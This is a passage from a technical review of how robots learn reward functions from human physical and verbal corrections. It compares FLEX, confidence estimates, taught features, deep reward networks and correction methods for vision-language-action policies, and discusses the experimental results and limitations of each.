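ALGAE matched FLEX when the robot only needed a new feature, and did much worse when a feature was too narrow. This is partly because the researchers built the scenarios from the three edits that FLEX can make. The comparison with the single request is more informative, because that method could make any edit. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, which suggests that dividing the work into steps makes the language model more reliable.

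In the next experiment, a simulated seven-joint arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects changed between them. In the coffee task, the person wanted the arm to avoid all electronics. She first asked it by mistake to go near a bowl, then told it not to spill on her laptop, and later told it to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone lay in the same place as the laptop, so a robot that avoided only laptops still behaved correctly. Its mistake became visible in the fifth scene, after the laptop was gone. The confidence test can be misled in the same way when the arrangement of objects lets one feature stand in for another.

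In this task and two similar ones, FLEX reached the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it for the rest of the series. The other methods needed more corrections, and their performance fell as corrections accumulated. ALGAE could not remove the bowl feature after the person changed her mind.

Before the phone scene, FLEX had not seen the person object to a phone, so it could do well only by broadening "laptop" to "electronics." That guess was right because the researchers had decided that she cared about all electronics. If she were worried only about an old laptop with her family photos on it, the same guess would make the arm take needless detours around calculators. According to the paper, FLEX works for widely shared preferences and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

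In the final experiment, 12 people typed their own corrections to a simulated arm. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They also rated it higher than the removal method for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.031). Differences in ease of use and collaboration were not significant.

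The researchers then combined these typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm. FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the series, while the other methods got worse. The participants worded the corrections themselves but did not choose the preferences, because the researchers showed them the path each task required. The preferences behind those paths, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, were the kind a language model can guess, so the study could not show how FLEX handles an unusual preference. Nobody corrected the real arm while it was learning, because some of the other methods produced erratic motions that would have been unsafe.

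### Two ways to detect a missing feature

FLEX's sufficiency judgement and the situational confidence estimate β̂ both help a robot decide whether its features are enough. FLEX's language model compares the person's words with the names of the features, whereas β̂ compares her push with the lightest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount.

Words can reveal a missing feature that can't be detected from the push alone. If the laptop is on the woman's side of the arm, her push away from her body is also an efficient push away from the laptop, so β̂ is high. But if she says "not so close to me" and the list contains only the laptop, the table and efficiency, there is good reason for the language model to add a feature. Words would also help the seated woman who can only reach the arm from the side. Her push looks inefficient, but "lower, please" clearly matches the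 height feature.

The language model can miss things too. If she pushes without speaking, it has nothing to judge. It is also given only a feature's name, so it can't check whether the formula measures what she means. When people demonstrated keeping the cup low in the 2020 study, the robot's low confidence correctly suggested that its table feature didn't quite match what they meant. A language model given "keep the cup close to the table" and a list that included a table feature would probably conclude that nothing was missing.

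FLEX's yes-or-no decision about adding a feature is also less informative than a number. With β̂, designers can choose one threshold for ignoring a push and a stricter one for starting a lesson, or shrink the update gradually.

The researchers did test the judgement separately from the rest of FLEX, as part of the whole add step. They ran each type of edit on its own in the seven grid scenarios, with 15 random seeds per scenario. The add step gave the wrong result in 9 of 105 trials, the generalize step in 6 and the mask step in 4. An error in the add step could mean adding a feature the robot didn't need, failing to add one it did, or adding the wrong one.

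Four of the seven scenarios needed a new feature, so 60 trials called for an addition and 45 did not. The paper does not report how the nine errors divide between these two groups. If all nine were failures to add the right feature, the error rate in the first group would be 15%, and if all nine were unnecessary additions, the rate in the second would be 20%. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, and the kitchen correction names the stove, so corrections in people's own words would probably be harder to judge.

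If errors in the three steps were independent, at least one would occur in about 17% of corrections. FLEX's scores in the grid were better than that rate might suggest. This may be because a wrong edit does not always change the robot's path, and because the scores came from only five other seeds.

These error rates are more than the 2020 study of pushes reported for β̂, but they don't show which test is better, because neither paper tried both tests on the same corrections. A robot could run both and ask the person when the results disagree. It should not wait for a low β̂ before considering her words, because it would then miss cases where a known feature hides the missing one.

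### Vague words, invented features and faulty code

Vague phrases helped less than specific ones in the *QuickLAP* driving simulations, but they still reduced error. Averaged over the four scenes, error was 0.51 with steering alone, 0.28 when the simulated driver also said "Be careful" and 0.17 when the driver instead said "Steer clear of the cone". But the language model also received information about how the steering had changed each feature, and the robot already had a feature for cones. FLEX has no push to use as evidence. When several objects could explain a correction, it prompts the language model to choose the most likely one, so the robot may add the wrong feature without considering the right one.

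An unnecessary feature gives the robot another possible explanation for everything the person does later. If the laptop and the bowl are close together, the robot can wrongly attribute a correction about the laptop to a new bowl feature. FLEX prompts the language model not to add a feature merely because an object is in the scene, and its mask step checks each new feature in the same round of edits. But that step uses the same language model, which may repeat its mistake and leave the feature on the list at least until the person makes another correction.

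The code can be wrong even when the feature's name is right. A reversed sign does little harm, because the robot can learn a negative weight from demonstrations, but a wrong formula is harder to correct. FLEX gives the language model an example program that adds up how far the robot's hand intrudes on each matching object, then divides by the number of objects. If the new code follows this example, the feature's value for a path over the laptop is halved when there is also a phone at the other end of the table. The example also ignores height, so it gives the same value whether the hand passes just above an object or a metre over it. No weight on such a feature would make the arm clear a laptop by a safe height.

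Bobu and colleagues suggested checking features that people teach with traces by recalculating β̂ with the new feature on the robot's list. A robot that has recorded the person's push could check new code the same way. If β̂ stays low, the language model may have chosen the wrong feature or written faulty code. The FLEX experiments did not include this check, and it would not catch a feature that is merely correlated with the right one.

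### Asking about features the robot already has

In Merker and colleagues' *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot starts the conversation by asking about known features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because the person may care about them but have neglected them while concentrating on something else.

How much variance counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who optimize the feature and others who ignore it. They fit a chi-squared curve to the variances from each group, much as Bobu and colleagues did with β̂. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variances it observed. It names them using a sentence template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with those features in mind.

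This method can't find a missing feature, because the robot can only calculate the variance of something it already measures. A language model also removes features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task. The filter spares people pointless questions, but it could prevent the robot from asking about something only this person cares about.

Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot named the unclear feature in one condition, showed the path it would currently take in another, and only asked for more demonstrations in the third. The robot's reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it named the feature, and got worse by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

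Most of this advantage came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, it treated them as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others. It had no basis for this in the other conditions, because it had no information about what people were concentrating on. When the researchers interpreted the demonstrations from all three conditions this way, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). When they gave every demonstration equal weight, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature.

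The question still influenced what people did. Most participants said they had concentrated on the feature the robot named. When they only watched the robot's path, they often misidentified the unclear feature, even though the researchers had told them all four goals of the task. Methods that expect a person to diagnose the robot's problem by watching it may therefore be unreliable. But only five participants liked the explanation best, while five preferred watching the path and two preferred neither. The study also assumed perfect detection, since the explanation always named the right feature.

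### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Some preferences are hard to express by moving the arm. If a person doesn't want a cup next to her laptop, pushing the robot does not move the two objects apart. Ngui and colleagues let people correct the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the arm's path, speed and posture stay the same, none of them can explain why she made the change.

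The method learns new features from these edits in much the same way as from feature traces. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, a person starts each edit with the laptop under the arm's path and moves the laptop away. Ngui and colleagues intended people to do this in extended reality, with a virtual arm and objects. People then don't have to hold a real arm over a real laptop, and they can change an object's properties as well as its position, for example by replacing a full cup with an empty one.

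Scene edits helped to separate the laptop from the cup beside it, but only with one model, which received each object's position relative to the robot's hand. For this model, moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the hand right, so it can learn from either kind of correction. It was also the only model that learned a consistent feature from both kinds in a simpler scene with no misleading cup. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* learned little from scene edits. Two models that represented the scene as a graph of connected objects learned to avoid too wide an area.

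The graph models did better than the older network when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. They learned almost perfectly that the robot didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed, whereas the older network had no information about the cup and treated both cases alike. The researchers collected traces with open and closed cups by moving the robot rather than the objects, and labelled the closed-cup traces as showing no preference. The result therefore shows the value of giving the robot information about objects, but it is not evidence for scene edits.

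The researchers generated all the training examples themselves and plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. Even a clear edit leaves some ambiguity. When a person moves the laptop away from the arm, she may also move it away from the cup, closer to the wall or out of her reach. If its own motion is held fixed, the robot can tell which object she moved, but it may still need her words to learn which of those changes she wanted.

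## Would a more flexible reward model remove the problem?

The methods so far add features one at a time, and each relies on a person or a language model to identify what is missing. A robot could skip that step by learning its reward with a neural network that takes in raw measurements or camera images. An image of the woman, the laptop and the cup contains most of what the robot needs to work out how close the arm comes to her, and a large enough network can approximate almost any function of its input. Designers would no longer have to guess what users care about, and no correction would fall outside the hypothesis space because designers had left out a feature.

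This argument is right about what a network can represent, but the robot also has to find the right function from a few corrections. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that a robot learning after deployment must restrict itself to a low-dimensional set of rewards, because people give it too little data to learn directly from raw observations.

### Taught features against a deep reward network

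*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* compared deep inverse reinforcement learning with having people teach features through traces. Deep inverse reinforcement learning fits a neural network's reward to complete demonstrations. It raises the reward of the demonstrated paths and lowers the reward of the paths the planner currently produces, until the planner's paths resemble the demonstrations.

A seven-joint arm did three tasks, and in each it lacked one feature that mattered: closeness to a laptop, height above the table, or closeness to a person. It already had another feature that mattered equally and a cup-tilt feature that did not matter. The deep network received these known features and 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects. An expert provided up to ten recordings for each method. The demonstrations averaged 61 states and the traces 39, but the robot that learned from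 traces also received pushes to set its weights.

The rewards built on taught features were closer to the true reward across the arm's reach than the deep network's were, whatever the amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Their error fell as the expert added traces, while the network's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations. The network's results also depended more on which demonstrations it received (p = 0.025). When the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points, the taught features again did better (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

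The advantage was much smaller in behaviour than in reward accuracy. When the results are converted to effect sizes, the learning method accounts for about 36% of the variance in reward error that the other factors leave unexplained, but only about 2% of the variance in path quality. A robot can plan a reasonable path with a fairly inaccurate reward, as long as the errors do not change which path scores best.

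The result is also dated. The researchers compared their own method with a network that had two layers of 128 units and was trained from scratch on ten demonstrations, and they did not try images. They concede that the network might catch up with even more data, though this would mean more work for the person. The true reward in every task was also a weighted sum of features, which is the form their method assumes. A preference that can't be written as such a sum would have given the network a better chance.

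### Learning from comparisons

Mehta and Losey reached a more favourable result for networks in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot also learns a reward from raw states, but it does so by comparing short segments of motion. When a person corrects part of a path, the robot assumes that her version is better than the segment it replaced. It also assumes that her version is better than slightly altered copies of it, which the robot generates with the same kind of smooth deformation that spreads a push along a path. It trains its network with the Bradley–Terry formula used for feature traces, but compares the total rewards of two segments instead of a feature's values in two states. The robot likewise compares each demonstration with altered copies of it, and when a person ranks several paths, it takes the comparisons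 directly from her ranking.

A single correction therefore yields many training examples, but training on the altered copies relies on the strong assumption that the correction is better than all of them. Suppose the woman lowers the cup and accidentally tips it. Some altered copies hold the cup more upright, yet the robot trains its network to score them below her version. Mistakes that vary between corrections may cancel out, but Mehta and Losey acknowledge that a persistent bias would mislead the robot, for example if a person can't reach the far side of a table.

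They tested the method with 15 people and a seven-joint arm that had no features. Each person taught one task with two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Five of them taught the arm to keep away from their bodies, which is what the woman in the earlier examples wanted. The robot had lower regret on that task than with any of three other methods that learn without features (p < 0.05). On the other two tasks, it beat two of those methods, but the paper reports no significant advantage over the third, a network that copied people's motions.

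Six inputs is not many, but teaching and training took about ten minutes in all, and the robot did not use what it had learned until its next attempt. The woman who pushes an arm during a 15-second task wants the rest of that task to change.

A separate experiment with a six-joint arm and ten simulated people compared the network with two robots that used features. One had a fixed list of features and learned by the coactive rule, and the other learned missing features from traces. All three received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and the second feature-based robot also received the traces. The table compares the network's final regret with theirs.

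| Features available at the start | Keep close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No significant difference | Worse than traces, no significant difference from fixed list | Worse than both |
| Only distance to the goal | Better than traces, no significant difference from fixed list | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

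Features hurt when the list was incomplete, although a complete list helped. In another simulation, with 500 artificial people, a robot that lacked one of three features got worse as people answered more of its questions, because it attributed every answer to the two features it had.

This experiment measured something different from the 2021 comparison, which may be why their results seem to conflict. The 2021 study checked the reward across the arm's whole reach, often far from any recording. Mehta and Losey measured how well the arm did the task the simulated person had just taught it. A network can learn to behave well along a path that someone has corrected 19 times and still have the wrong reward elsewhere. Their network was also trained on corrections of its own mistakes, whereas the 2021 demonstrations could not be adapted to the network's mistakes. In both studies, the researchers'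 own method performed better.

### Using the moments before a correction

Wang gets more training data from each correction by including what the robot did before the person stepped in. Her method builds two sets of comparisons. For the first, it compares the corrected path with the robot's abandoned plan at 30 points and assumes that the corrected state is better at each one. Unlike Mehta and Losey's altered copies, these comparisons do not imply that the correction was the best one available. For the second, it ranks each state before the intervention above the next, assuming that the robot's behaviour looked a little worse at each step until the person intervened.

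The data came from 120 people who made 876 corrections to a seven-joint arm moving objects. A neural network learned a value function from each set of comparisons, and Wang tested these functions on corrections left out of training. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while those from before it were better for predicting when the person would intervene. In one set of runs, the predicted time was off by an average of 0.94 seconds using comparisons from before the intervention, and by 1.18 seconds using the point-by-point comparisons from after it. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, and performance did not drop significantly for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

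Sharing data between people could solve much of the network's data problem, because a new user would not have to start from nothing. However, Wang's training process used the true goal of each task, which a household robot would not have. People moving objects to a target also have more in common than people with personal preferences about laptops or privacy, so it's unclear how well sharing would work for such preferences.

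The method also relies on a feature list, because its network takes in seven hand-designed features, such as progress towards the goal and how closely the motion matches what a person would expect. A flexible function of these features did far better than a weighted sum. For the point-by-point comparisons, it reduced the mismatch between the inferred and true goals from 1.57 to 0.07 (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). But none of the seven features measures distance to a person or a laptop. If the woman stops the arm because it is too close to her, the network can't represent her reason, however it combines the features.

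The timing of her corrections might help reveal such a gap. If the learned value stays steady until she intervenes, she may be reacting to something the features don't capture. Wang did not test this, and has not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

### Correcting a robot that has no explicit reward

Many recent robots have no separate reward model. A vision-language-action policy is a neural network, pretrained on recordings of robots at work, that takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs the arm's next movements. It has no weight on cup height that a person could raise by pushing the arm. Any objective its designers gave it is implicit in the recordings it learned to imitate.

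Researchers therefore use corrections in other ways. In *FlowCorrect* (2026), a person nudges the arm through a virtual-reality controller, and the robot adds the nudge to the policy's movement. The nudge fades when the person lets go, much as an arm under impedance control returns to its path, but the recorded nudges are then used to train a small add-on to the policy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes systems that learn to copy what a person does when taking over. It also describes one that treats the start of a takeover as a penalty, which avoids assuming that the person's movements were close to ideal.

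In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) examined which failures a very simple correction can repair. They ran two pretrained policies on 90 simulated tasks that the policies had not been fine-tuned on. One annotator sorted the instructions that led to failures into four groups.

| Type of failure | Share of failing instructions for each policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
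| Task misunderstanding | 47% and 50% | Takes the wrong bowl when asked for "the middle bowl" |
| Perception failure | 25% and 22% | Takes a can when asked for the milk |
| Execution misalignment | 23% and 22% | Reaches for the right object but stops too high |
| Multi-step planning | 5% and 7% | Finishes the first step and abandons the second |

The correction is one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts it into a direction, a size and a time window. The robot adds that movement to the policy's output, then finishes the task using the policy alone. This can only help with execution misalignment, because a small extra movement can't correct a mistake about which bowl the person meant.

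The researchers moved the base of a real robot arm and gave it a one-sentence correction for each set of trials that failed. With these corrections, success at picking up and placing a familiar object rose from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes, which need several steps, failed every time with or without the correction. In simulation, replaying the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers did not test how many of those attempts would have succeeded on a retry without a correction. They also wrote the corrections themselves, so the study does not show how well ordinary users would do.

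A correction that fixes one attempt can make another fail. When the researchers replayed a correction on all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successes to fail. The robot had no way to detect when the extra movement was needed.

Kwon and colleagues compare the other failures to hypothesis space misspecification, because this form of correction can't express what the person means, however often she repeats it. A more flexible policy doesn't remove that limit if people can correct it only in a form that expresses too little. Their percentages also measure failures to complete a task, so a policy that delivers the coffee but passes uncomfortably close to the woman would count as a success. The study therefore can't show how often a sentence would satisfy a preference like hers.

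A new instruction can express more than a small movement can, but the policy may be unable to act on it. In *RoboThink* (2026), a trained policy given the correct instruction after the robot had begun the wrong task succeeded in only 7% of episodes. Success rose to 91% when the robot first reversed its movements, which returned it to states from which the policy could do the new task. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues changed the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, and found that words contribute only weakly to the movements such policies generate. They warn that a policy can complete a task by inferring it from the scene. So even if the arm does the right thing after the woman speaks, her words may not be the reason.

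### Bringing the cost function back

One of the more successful ways of correcting a pretrained policy reintroduces an explicit cost. In the system that Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, describe, a person takes control when the robot is about to fail, shows it what to do and explains why in a sentence. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then writes a cost of the form

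cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. For "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", the gate could be 1 near the plate, and the correction cost would measure tilt. The task cost keeps the robot moving towards its goal. The policy does not change. It proposes several movements, and whenever the cost exceeds a threshold, the robot predicts the result of each and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

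The researchers gave five to eight corrections per task in simulation and three to six on a real arm. In simulation, fine-tuning the policy on the same corrections helped in the situations where people had given them, but not when objects moved or the scene changed. The written costs helped in those cases too. On the real arm, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the task stages with the written costs, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, but it was not significantly better than the uncorrected policy when only the objects' positions changed. In a simulated coffee-mug task, the robot reached 84% success with the written costs after eight corrections, and 28% with fine-tuning after at least as many.

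This is good evidence that a robot learns more from a few corrections when it uses them to infer a reason. The method also has the problems described earlier with features that a language model writes. Its cost functions can only measure spatial relationships between things the robot has located, so they do not explicitly represent contact forces or physical properties the robot can't observe.

### Checking whether a correction made sense

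Bahety and colleagues' robot also tests its explanation of each correction. It first checks that the average cost was higher before the person took over than while she was correcting the arm. It then checks that the cost would have crossed the threshold before she took over. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the cost and tries again.

These checks come close to testing whether any candidate reward explains the correction, but they are easy to pass. The threshold is the lowest cost recorded before the takeover while the gate was open, so the second check mostly confirms that the gate opened and that the cost varied. The first check tests only the direction of the change. If the woman pulls the arm away from her body and the cup drops a little, a cost on cup height would pass, and so would a cost on closeness to her. The situational confidence estimate could catch that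 mistake by measuring how much effort she would have wasted if she had only wanted the cup lower. Bahety and colleagues rely on her sentence to steer the model towards the right explanation, and they say that passing the checks does not guarantee that the explanation is right.

If the checks keep failing, the robot keeps its last attempt at an explanation and continues. The failures are evidence that it did not understand the person, but the method does not have it tell the person so or set the cost function aside.

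Other recent systems estimate related kinds of uncertainty. *AutoIntervene* (2026) assesses the policy rather than a correction, and hands control to a person when the policy's proposed movements lack support. *BEE* (2026) predicts how consistently people correct each part of a movement, and lets the policy depart further from their corrections where those corrections vary. Low consistency could mean that people don't care about that part of the movement, or that they are responding to something the robot has not taken into account. According to *Body and Soul* (2026), a system called Mostly Harmless keeps a person's original instruction when it finds little evidence that rewording it would help. The woman could not learn from any of these signals that the robot had failed to make sense of her push.

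Mehta and Losey's robot trains three networks on the same data, and disagreement among them could be a starting point for such a signal. When the networks disagree about which of two paths is better, the robot can show her both and ask. But it uses disagreement only to choose its questions. If the laptop has always been on her side of the table, all three networks may learn to avoid the laptop and agree completely.

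Situational confidence is also hard to apply to a network. If the reward depends directly on the positions of all the arm's joints, the test fails as it does with a single estimate for seven independent features, and no effort ever counts as wasted. A low training error isn't reassuring either, since a flexible model can fit almost any correction in its training data.

The robot can still test a network by predicting corrections it has not trained on, as Wang did. This needs more corrections, from situations where the competing explanations predict different ones. A robot with three features may be able to flag the woman's first push as unexplained. A neural network may represent her wish, but she might have to push the robot several times, with the laptop in different places, before either of them could tell whether it had learned the right thing.
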